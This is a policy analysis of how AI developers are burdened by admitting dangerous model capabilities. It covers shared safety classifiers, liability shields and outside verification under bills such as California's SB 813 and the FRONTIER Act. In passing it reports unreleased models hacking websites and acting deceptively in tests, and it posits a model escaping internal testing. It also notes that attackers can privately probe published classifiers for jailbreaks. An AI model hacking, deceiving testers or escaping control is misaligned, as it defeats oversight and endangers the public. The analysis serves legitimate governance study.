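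Users bear some of these burdens directly. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifier blocks before the model answers, and says that charging for them disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Users also objected when Fable 5 limited help with AI research without telling them. Fortune (2026) reported that the company apologized and made these safeguards visible, but that it warned users they might see more false alarms while it refined them.

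### Fitting safeguards into products

Karnofsky listed the work involved in installing Anthropic's classifiers, which went well beyond training them:

- connecting the classifiers to the systems that serve customers
- making those systems run smoothly and cheaply while keeping the classifiers strong enough
- updating the systems as the classifiers changed
- responding to customers whose harmless requests had been blocked
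- deciding which customers could have exemptions
- making sure that partners offering the models on other platforms used the same rules and classifiers.

A shared classifier with good documentation might shorten the first three jobs but would do little for the others. The work also depended on people across the company who had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. Karnofsky credited Anthropic's public policy with getting them to cooperate. He was unsure whether the result had been worth the effort.

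Some safeguards also require changes by customers. With Fable 5, Anthropic introduced a rule that it would keep business customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse spread across several sessions or accounts. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the rule posed real risks to its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". Many customers, particularly in regulated industries, found it hard to use models on those terms.

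Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a replacement in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems check it for misuse and send any warnings to the customer's staff. Anthropic designed this with more than 100 customers and with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose cloud services offer its models. The Stack reports that an Anthropic employee appeared to confirm the plan a day after OpenAI described similar technology.

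The two companies seem to have worked on the same problem separately. A common design could have saved them some engineering, and a bank using both companies' models would have had only one arrangement to approve. The cloud companies are well placed to offer one because each already serves many of the same customers.

### What developers already share

Openly released classifiers are the easiest safeguards to adopt. Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard are free to download, and a company that builds a product on an open-weight model can use one without training its own. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a newer multilingual classifier. Its developers paired harmful examples with harmless ones near the same boundary. The classifier gives a verdict of safe or unsafe, along with the most relevant category of harm.

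These tools cover many kinds of unwanted content. A developer with a model above a weapons threshold needs a classifier that makes finer distinctions, for instance between ordinary virology and work toward a weapon. It also needs evidence that the classifier can withstand determined experts when attached to its own model. Starting from an open classifier might save the developer months, but it could not just install one and declare its safeguards adequate.

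Developers also need the government's help with safeguards for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. In 2025 Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration announced a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, with 96 percent accuracy in preliminary tests. Anthropic uses it on conversations with Claude. The company said it would share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, so that they could build their own classifiers with the agency.

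Developers of open-weight models can share methods for filtering training data, which prevent a model from learning dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text related to biological threats from the training data of models with about seven billion parameters. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even with 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. OpenAI also filtered the training data for its open-weight gpt-oss models, reusing filters it had developed for GPT-4o.

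The Frontier Model Forum handles more sensitive exchanges. In testimony to Congress, its director, Chris Meserole (2026), listed its six members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. Members can therefore warn one another about ways around their safeguards, attempts to gain unauthorized access, and dangerous abilities in their models.

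The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) and improved safety protocols. This is the Forum's own account, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much work the exchanges saved. xAI and all Chinese developers are outside the Forum. Developers outside it can use published papers and open classifiers, but they have no right to what members share privately.

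Companies that make DNA to order already have access to shared safeguards. Two nonprofits, IBBIS and SecureDNA, provide free software that checks whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen or toxin, so a small manufacturer does not have to develop its own. But when the software flags an order, someone still has to find out whether the customer has a legitimate use for it, which takes skilled staff and can delay the sale. A manufacturer that does no screening avoids the staffing expense and the delay, so free software does not remove the need for common rules. AI classifiers are also cheaper to obtain than to operate well, so sharing them would not remove that need either.

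### Attackers, competition law and open weights

Publishing a safeguard may help people defeat it. Someone who downloads a classifier can test requests against it in private, with no risk that a company will notice and close their account. If every developer used the same classifier, a weakness in it would leave all of them vulnerable.

Developers can reduce the first problem by publishing a method while keeping the trained classifier private. Sharma and colleagues published their constitutions and results but left out some details to protect the system. Developers can reduce the second by using a shared classifier alongside their own. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier worked better together than either did alone, apparently because they made different mistakes.

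Developers also have a commercial reason to keep their best safeguards to themselves. A company whose filter blocks fewer harmless requests has a better product, and it may be able to release a powerful model sooner. Anthropic has published its methods anyway, but its current classifiers and its records of wrongly blocked requests would be more valuable to a rival than the published methods. Requiring developers to share such classifiers and records could weaken their incentive to improve them, unless the companies that benefited helped pay for the work.

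Competition law may also limit sharing. Regulators have more reason to object to an agreement about which requests to refuse or which customers to exempt than to a warning about a newly discovered weakness, because the agreement determines what rival companies sell and to whom, while the warning has little effect on competition. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members' lawyers helped define what the agreement would cover. In a later brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for sharing. This suggests that the companies are cautious, but not that competition law has stopped any particular exchange.

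In 2015, Congress protected companies from antitrust liability when they exchanged information about cyber threats for security purposes, and it could write a comparable protection for sharing AI safeguards. Developers can also avoid most of the antitrust risk by releasing a tool publicly, since that requires no agreement with a rival.

Open-weight models are harder to safeguard because users can remove both the classifier and the model's refusals. Filtering the training data lasts longer, but O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, for example by a search tool. Filtering also works better for specialist knowledge than for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill.

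Another limit of filtering is that it has to happen before training, whereas developers usually test for dangerous abilities afterward. If the tests show that the model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to retrain it on filtered data or keep the weights private. A shared filter therefore makes it less likely that an open-weight developer will have to concede such a result, but once the model exists, the filter does little to reduce what the developer loses by conceding it.

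### Protection against state-backed theft

Developers cannot share protection for model weights as they can share a classifier, because security depends on each company's own staff, buildings, networks and suppliers. A rival's security plan may help a developer decide what to do, but the developer still has to control who can reach its weights, watch for misuse by those people, and check the equipment that stores and runs the model.

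The strongest grade of protection is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable cyber institutions. RAND judged it impossible at present and, in the passage that Anthropic quotes, added that reaching it will probably require help from the national security community.

If Karnofsky was right that protection against states would mean a pause or something close to it, much of the burden is slower work, which a free security plan would not prevent. Even partial measures took a concerted effort. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave its systems, which makes it harder to steal a very large file such as a model's weights. Karnofsky considered this reasonable but worried that the focus on such measures had drawn attention away from less glamorous security work.

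Developers can still get some outside help with securing their model weights. Governments can share intelligence about attackers, and chip makers and cloud companies can build protections that several developers buy. Developers could even keep their weights in a common secure facility, though a single breach might then expose several companies' models. Shared classifiers would have done little to relieve the pressure Karnofsky described, because it came from thresholds that required securing the weights.

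## The case for protecting disclosed risks from liability

Common rules and shared safeguards reduce D and S in the inequality above, but a developer that concedes a dangerous capability still faces L, the legal exposure that its finding creates. Several proposals would reduce L by giving developers legal protection in exchange for publishing safety information or passing outside checks. Most would protect a developer equally whether it conceded or denied having a dangerous capability.

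### How a candid finding creates legal exposure

Many lawsuits over harm from an AI model would rest on negligence. The victim would have to show that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions against a harm it could have foreseen, and that this failure caused the injury. Suppose a developer writes that it cannot rule out that its model would help a novice make a nerve agent, and a customer then uses the model to make one. The written finding would be strong evidence that the developer foresaw the harm. If the developer had released the model with weak safeguards, the victim could also argue that it consciously disregarded the danger, and in many states a jury can add punitive damages for conscious disregard.

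A developer that keeps a dangerous finding private may still have to hand it over in a lawsuit. In American courts, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, including drafts and internal messages. Requests for legal advice are usually exempt, but the underlying test results are not. A cautious legal department may therefore prefer that staff never write down their conclusions.

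A regulator can demand the same documents without waiting for a victim to sue. On October 14, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. An agency spokesperson told CBS News that the FTC was gathering information about potential consumer protection violations. Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on the same day the company was pitching its shares to investors. Anthropic had warned those investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models, according to *The FTC is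 demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

The FTC inquiry is weak evidence that admitting a model has a dangerous capability attracts regulators. It followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or took deceptive steps in testing, and the FTC would have had reason to investigate those regardless of what the companies had found about thresholds. But a demand for documents on safeguards could easily cover threshold findings, and the marketing materials would let the agency compare those findings with what the companies told customers.

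That comparison could favor a candid developer. A company that had published a dangerous-capability finding would have a good answer to a charge of deception, whereas one that advertised a model as safe while its own staff thought otherwise would not. A group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI on the same day as the subpoenas, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of its chatbot. Securities law also penalizes companies that hide material risks from investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A general warning like this is much easier for a company to make than a threshold finding, because it does not commit the company to safeguards for any particular model.

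Good records can also help a developer defend itself. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that American courts already give weight to voluntary safety standards, and that they ask what precautions were reasonable, not only what was customary. In a 1932 case, a court faulted a tugboat owner for not carrying a working radio, although many other tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo at stake. The paper also cites research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that thorough documentation of good governance can significantly reduce liability.

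L therefore depends on what the developer does after it concedes a danger. Installing strong safeguards gives it evidence of care, but if it releases the model without protection, its own finding helps a victim prove the case against it. Some liability risk remains even for a careful developer, because it can't be sure how a jury will judge its safeguards after a catastrophe.

### Four kinds of protection

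Legislators can reduce this exposure in several ways, which differ in how much they take from the victim.

| Protection | What it does | Does it favor a developer that concedes? |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity from suit | Defeats the victim's claim | Only if conceding is a condition of getting it |
| Presumption of reasonable care | Makes the court assume the developer was careful until the victim shows otherwise | Only if conceding is a condition of getting it |
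| Bar on using a report as evidence | Lets the victim sue, but not use the report to prove fault | Yes, if victims can still use a report that falsely denied the danger |
| Confidentiality | Stops the body that receives a report from publishing it or passing it on | Usually, because a concession contains more that could damage the developer |

Immunity and the presumption would normally protect a developer whatever it had found, so they reduce the damages it might owe after wrongly denying the danger as well as those it might owe after conceding it. In the earlier example, suppose equal rules have already cut D to 20, so that conceding costs 40 + 20 + 30 = 90 and denying costs 70. Suppose also that damages to victims make up 300 of the 500 in P, the penalty if the truth comes out, and that q, the chance of exposure, is still 0.1.

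| Protection | Cost of conceding | Cost of denying | The developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 70 | denies |
| Immunity whatever the finding (L = 0, P = 200) | 60 | 40 | denies |
| Immunity that the developer loses if it lies (L = 0, P = 500) | 60 | 70 | concedes |
| Protection for the concession alone (L = 0, P = 500) | 60 | 70 | concedes |
| Protection for the concession that removes half of L | 75 | 70 | denies |

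Unconditional immunity makes the developer better off but doesn't change its decision, because both costs fall by 30. Protecting the concession alone changes the decision, but only if it removes more than two-thirds of L. A bar on evidence might not remove that much, because it wouldn't affect a statutory duty that the finding triggers or an investigation that it prompts.

In the table, immunity that a developer loses by lying works as well as protection that covers only the concession. In practice it would be less effective, because a developer in the zone of ambiguity would keep its immunity if it sincerely believed its denial.

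### Ball's exchange of certification for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for trading legal protection for oversight. A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that write safety standards. A developer could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit the developer once a year and certify that it met the standards. In return, nobody could sue the developer in tort, the law of civil injuries, for harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

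The developer would lose this protection if it behaved recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence, and the private body could withdraw it for breaking the rules. Ball expected some developers to look for the most lenient body, so the commission could revoke the license of any body it found negligent. Every developer certified by that body would then lose its protection, which would give careful companies a reason to avoid a body known to be lax.

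Ball's main argument for the exchange is that general-purpose technologies need different treatment under liability law. A victim of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody expects an electricity company to pay for crimes that its customers commit with electricity. Negligence liability depends on what harm a company could have foreseen, and Ball doubts that foreseeability sets any useful limit when the product is intelligence, which people use in everything they do. Juries award very different sums for similar injuries, and plaintiffs tend to pursue the richest company involved even if another was more to blame. Ball also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money paid in tort litigation, compared with 85 percent under the federal program for vaccine injuries.

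The comparison with telephones is weakest for a model that has crossed a weapons threshold, because the developer has tested the model and concluded that it could substantially help a user make a weapon such as a nerve agent. A telephone company has no comparable finding about its network. Kierans and colleagues prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where operators remain liable for harm done by third parties if the operators failed to provide adequate security.

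Ball's protection also has gaps where a developer might want it most. It excludes claims under statutes, including consumer protection laws, so it would not have helped Anthropic or OpenAI with the FTC. It also excludes harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when a model escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. It would therefore do little for a developer that makes a concession about automated AI research, which mostly concerns internal use. Because the protection is written for misuse by users, it might not cover harm done by someone who stole the weights.

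Ball allows for weaker versions. Immunity could apply only up to a fixed amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, developers would get either a presumption of reasonable care or no protection. The presumption could also replace immunity for every claim, though Ball thinks some companies might then decline to join. A limit on the amount of harm would preserve the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, but it would also leave developers exposed to liability in the cases that capability thresholds concern.

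The exception for recklessness would also favor developers that avoid looking closely for risks. A person is reckless, roughly, if they know of a serious risk and disregard it. A developer's written admission of a risk helps a victim prove that the developer knew, which makes the developer more likely to lose its protection. The legal protection alone would not correct this, but certification could if the private body set its own tests and treated poor testing as a breach.

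### Protection in return for publishing safety information

Two bills would make protection from liability depend on publication instead of certification. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one of them, the federal Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, in June 2025. It concerns professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI in their work for clients. A client harmed by an AI error could not sue the developer if the developer had published a description of the model and its design specifications and had told professionals about the model's known limits and failures. The developer would have to keep these documents up to date, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or engaged in willful misconduct.

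The RISE Act would give developers a reason to disclose ordinary defects, since a developer that concealed a known failure would risk losing its immunity. It would offer little protection to a developer that reports that its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold, because the immunity applies when professionals use AI to serve clients, which does not describe a person making a weapon.

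Illinois Senate Bill 3444, from 2026, would shield the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion in property damage. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois enacted a separate frontier-model bill, Senate Bill 315, in July.

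Under SB 3444, a developer that published a report would qualify for protection whether it admitted or denied a danger. But an admission could later help a victim show that the developer had known of the risk, as it could under Ball's exception for recklessness. A vague, reassuring report would therefore be safer, unless the victim could prove that the developer had not believed it.

### How California's SB 813 lost its legal protection

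California considered a version of Ball's exchange and dropped the protection before enacting the rest. When Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in 2025, his office said that developers meeting voluntary standards would be eligible for "certain legal protections". The attorney general would designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. Those organizations would have to plan how developers would tell them about risks and incidents, so the bill connected protection with disclosure, but only disclosure to the certifier.

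Under California's SB 813, if an organization had certified a model or application at the time of the injury, a defendant could defeat a claim for personal injury or property damage unless its misconduct was intentional. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this "near total immunity" and noted that it would cover companies using the AI as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in a certified self-driving system and puts the cars on public roads anyway. When one kills a pedestrian, the family cannot sue the company or the system's developer.

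Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill, and Ball's paper lists a fellowship there. The Consumer Attorneys of California predictably opposed the bill, but so did the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet. The business groups complained about unclear criteria and the exclusion of industry from the certifying organizations.

In April 2025 McNerney agreed to replace the near-immunity with a rebuttable presumption. Under this version, described in the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken due care unless the victim rebutted this with evidence, and other companies would get no protection. By January 2026 the presumption no longer appeared in the summary of the bill's provisions in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), though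 an older note on court costs still mentioned it. TechNet now objected that the bill "lacks clear incentives".

The 2026 successor is a heavily amended version of the same bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analyzed the June version, which would have created a state commission to write standards for auditors. The legislature dropped the commission as well. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026, and the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney described it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1.

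*SB 813*, as published by GovBuddy (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for independent verification organizations, the licensed private bodies that will assess AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. The act does not grant developers immunity or presume that they took care. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A developer can offer the audit as evidence that it was careful, and the court decides how much weight to give it.

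The Consumer Attorneys had argued in 2025 that courts could already do this, so the clause may change little. It does not stop a victim from using an audit's findings. If the auditor recorded a dangerous capability and the developer released the model without adequate safeguards, the report could help the victim. Under the act, failing to meet one of its standards also does not by itself create liability, but that is different from protecting a developer that reports a danger.

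### The case against shielding developers

Opponents argue that the threat of damages is one of the few things that make safety profitable. A developer that expects to pay for harm will spend money to prevent it, including on dangers that no regulator has thought of. A certified developer with immunity has little financial reason to do more than certification requires. The Judiciary Committee expected developers to take a "check-the-box" approach to safety and certifiers to lower their standards as they competed for clients.

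The committee also foresaw that immunity could discourage companies from looking for dangers. The original SB 813 made an exception only for intentional misconduct, so companies using a certified model would have a reason not to examine it closely, so that nobody could show they had known it was dangerous. Protection for disclosed risks is supposed to prevent this behavior.

Victims would bear the losses. Someone who uses a model to attack a city may be dead, in prison or too poor to pay, which leaves the developer as the only defendant with substantial money. A developer that nobody can sue would also not need liability insurance, so no insurer would have a reason to inspect its safeguards or charge it more for taking risks. Ball replies that liability can damage insurance markets too. In the 1980s, makers of vaccines and aircraft, among others, found insurance unaffordable or impossible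 to get, largely because nobody could predict what courts would award.

Some of the critics want more liability than the law now imposes. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor affiliated with the Institute for Law and AI, proposed strict liability for certain harms from advanced AI. Under strict liability, a victim has to prove that the developer's system caused the harm but not that the developer was careless. Weil would add punitive damages when a smaller harm came close to being a catastrophe, because a company cannot pay for a disaster that bankrupts it. He would also require developers to carry insurance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, supported strict liability for general-purpose AI when the European Union was considering an AI liability directive, which the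 EU abandoned in early 2025. In the United States, a House Democrat has proposed a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

Strict liability might encourage honest findings better than immunity would. The victim would not have to prove that the developer foresaw the harm, so a written admission of the danger would add much less to the victim's case. The developer would owe damages whether it had admitted the danger, denied it or never looked for it, and its best way to avoid them would be to find the danger and install safeguards. The admission would still matter if the victim sought punitive damages for conscious disregard of a risk. Victims would also often struggle to prove causation. A developer worth far less than the harm it might cause would have too little to lose, which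 is why Weil's proposal depends on insurance and punitive damages in smaller cases.

A cap on liability is a possible compromise. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what the US nuclear industry owes for a radiation accident to the maximum insurance it can get. Kierans and colleagues note that this gets money to victims quickly but does nothing to limit the size of the accident. They suggest that a cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification. To encourage developers to admit dangerous capabilities, a cap, like immunity, would have to be conditional on candor.

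### Protecting the disclosure and leaving the harm

Supporters of legal protection can answer most of these objections by narrowing the protection. A statute could stop a victim from using a developer's concession to prove fault while leaving the victim free to sue over the harm. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a company makes a product safer after an accident, the victim cannot use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent or the product defective, but can use other evidence. Rule 407 does not cover a warning that a developer wrote before anyone was hurt.

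A comparable rule for threshold findings might protect a developer that reported promptly to a named public body and then installed the safeguards it had promised. The safeguards condition matters because if a developer reported a danger and then ignored it, the report may be the best evidence of its wrongdoing, and a victim should be able to use it. The rule would also have to exclude false denials. California's 2025 frontier AI law already prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

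Deciding how much to protect is harder. If the victim can still obtain the test results and question the staff who ran them, a good lawyer can often show what the developer knew without the formal finding, so protecting the finding does little for the developer. If the statute also covers the test results, it may prevent a victim from proving a sound case. As a compromise, a legislature could protect the written judgment that a threshold may have been crossed but not the data behind it. That would at least make it safer for staff to write down the judgment, which is where they have the most discretion. Whether such rules lead to more disclosures has to be judged from evidence in other industries.

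Few of the AI proposals and laws protect disclosure in this way. Ball's proposal, the RISE Act, SB 3444 and the original SB 813 all protect developers against claims for harm, and SB 813 as enacted protects neither disclosure nor developers. California's 2025 law comes closer by exempting two kinds of documents from public records requests: developers' reports of critical safety incidents and the summaries of internal risk assessments they send to the state. This confidentiality is limited, because a victim who sues can still demand the same documents from the developer.

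Other recent measures give enforcers more access to candid findings. The Illinois act lets the attorney general see auditors' reports on large developers. Under the draft Great American AI Act, a federal center would refer matters arising from developers' audits to the US attorney general for enforcement. In October 2026 a White House task force co-chaired by Andrew Ferguson, who also heads the FTC, announced that AI companies must immediately give notice of incidents and fix them. A developer deciding how frankly to write such a notice would have to consider whether the FTC could use it in an investigation.

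## The case for giving the finding to an outside body

Common rules, shared safeguards and legal protection would all reduce the burden on a developer that concedes its model has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold. Another proposal is to have an outside body decide whether the model has crossed it (a third-party determination). The safeguards, the delay and the legal exposure might burden the developer as much as before, but its staff could no longer avoid them by reaching a more convenient conclusion.

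If one outside body applied the same tests to every developer, no company would stand out for being candid. No developer could gain by denying what a rival had admitted, which was the problem in the two-developer example. Employees who couldn't rule out a dangerous capability would also no longer have to defend that expensive conclusion to their colleagues.

The developer would still control most of the evidence. Suppose, using the original invented numbers, that an adverse finding would leave it 170 worse off, and that withholding some test results would lower the chance of such a finding from 80 to 50 percent. The developer would then expect to gain 0.3 × 170 = 51 by withholding them. An outside finding therefore needs access rules strict enough to outweigh that gain, as well as an assessor who reports honestly and can measure the danger.

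### Three powers an outside body can hold

"Third-party assessment" is a loose term. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses it for a range of arrangements in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems. An outside body could hold any of three powers:

- checking compliance, meaning whether the developer followed its own rules
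- judging adequacy, meaning whether the developer's safeguards and risk management are good enough
- determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares checking compliance and judging adequacy to two parts of grading an essay. A professor can see at a glance whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes more work.

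If an outside auditor checks only compliance, the developer still decides whether its model has crossed a capability threshold. A company that ran the tests its framework promised has complied, even if the committee that judged the results favored the answer that would cost the company less. The auditor that Illinois will require from 2028 will check only compliance. A reviewer who judges whether the developer's risk management is adequate can come closer to checking the threshold finding itself, because a careless finding is a sign of poor risk management. But that reviewer may also decide that the safeguards are good enough whatever the model can do, and never settle whether it crossed the threshold.

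The power to stop a model's release is separate from all of these. A tester can find a model dangerous without having that power, which a government could hold without doing any testing itself.

### The FRONTIER Act and the developer's own thresholds

The most detailed American proposal for outside assessment is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July to replace their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. The bill applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

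| Tier | Revenue and AI spending | Main duties | Power that passes to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report serious incidents | None |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an annual auditor | Checking compliance |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Also retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) | Judging adequacy |

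A company must meet both figures to enter a tier. King points out that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything. With no revenue, it would escape the top tier and fall to the bottom one, where no outsider checks its findings. King would instead place a company in a tier if it met either figure. The bill allows the government only to raise the computing threshold. King would also let the government lower it, in case developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

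Large developers choose their own thresholds. Section 4 requires each developer to explain in its framework how it identifies these thresholds, how it assesses whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it then decides whether to release the model or use it internally. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for these frameworks, and could use them to make thresholds more comparable. However, the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this rulemaking authority "narrow".

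One clause in the bill requires the framework to explain how the developer uses a third party to assess the risk that a model will exceed the thresholds. But the developer picks the third party, and the bill does not require it to accept the third party's assessment.

The bill requires the developer to publish the results of its risk assessments when it releases a model. Knowingly making a false statement in that report is prohibited and carries fines of up to $1 million a day. The bill exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an optimistic but sincere finding would probably be allowed when the evidence is ambiguous.

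The annual auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied with its framework, describes any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. The developer may pay the auditor but may not make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor can see unredacted records, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

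The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on July 23. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed it as pending before one of them, Energy and Commerce. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted the committee to take it up that month and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17. Semafor described a competing Senate bill, which Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Majority Leader John Thune were drafting, as the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. If the FRONTIER Act does not pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

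### What the licensed verifier can see and do

To get a license from the Commerce Department, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it will use. Each very large developer then retains a licensed IVO of its choice.

The IVO can demand unredacted materials, records, staff time and access to systems. The developer may impose only security rules that are narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, and the IVO must describe any significant limit on its access in its report. A developer that refuses access faces fines of up to $1 million a day. Whether this would deter it depends on its chance of being caught. If the invented numbers above are in millions of dollars, six months of maximum fines would come to about 180. With a one in ten chance of exposure, the expected fine is 18, well below the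 51 that the developer gains by holding back test results, so the fines would deter it only if it also feared for its reputation.

At least every six months, the IVO reports on the adequacy of the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards. It sends the report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot negotiate changes to a finished report before the government sees it. Then a fixed exchange begins:

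- within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations
- within seven more days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether that is enough
- within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion.

The developer can be fined for failing to answer, but the bill sets no penalty for refusing to follow the recommendations. It does instruct the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might eventually fill this gap.

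An IVO can contradict a developer's threshold finding in substance, for example by reporting that the developer's tests were too weak to support it. It must also send an additional report within seven days if it determines that new information, including unexpected model capabilities, has invalidated an earlier favorable assessment. But the bill does not require the IVO to state whether a model has crossed a threshold. The developer makes that finding, which determines whether the safeguards its framework attaches to the threshold apply.

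Since the IVO will already have the records and access to staff, Congress could close most of this gap by requiring each report to include the IVO's own finding on every threshold in the framework. The developer would still choose where to set the thresholds, and it would have a new reason to set them high.

### Emergency orders

The bill's emergency powers are the closest it comes to an outside finding of danger. If an IVO determines that inadequate safeguards have created an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may also act without a referral. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons assistance, certain harmful acts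 without human oversight, or a model evading control. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending".

After a preliminary determination, the Secretary may suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days. The developer first gets a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding. The developer can demand a hearing within the department, where the Secretary has to justify the order, and can challenge a final order in federal court. Violations carry fines of up to $10 million a day, and willfully violating an order carries prison time.

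These orders are for models that are already close to causing a disaster. A capability threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards much earlier. Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, welcomed the bill but made a similar criticism. It wants the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

### The verifier gets immunity and the developer does not

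The FRONTIER Act does not shield developers from damages, unlike the exchange of certification for legal protection described in the previous section. Nor does it stop a victim from using an IVO's report as evidence. The bill overrides state rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk, but it preserves generally applicable laws, which should include ordinary negligence law.

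Developers would get some smaller protections. They could redact trade secrets and security details from published reports. The public could not obtain the IVO's reports through freedom-of-information requests. Other federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency procedure. Developers would also follow one set of transparency rules instead of several.

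L, the legal exposure, would therefore remain, and it could grow if an IVO recorded a weakness that the developer's own staff would have left out. The developer could not reduce this exposure by writing a softer finding, but it could try to reduce it by showing the IVO less.

The IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct. The victim would have to prove that misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, a small organization might not dare to assess a product that could cause billions of dollars in damage. But immunity also removes a financial reason to be careful, so the main risk to a negligent IVO would be losing its license.

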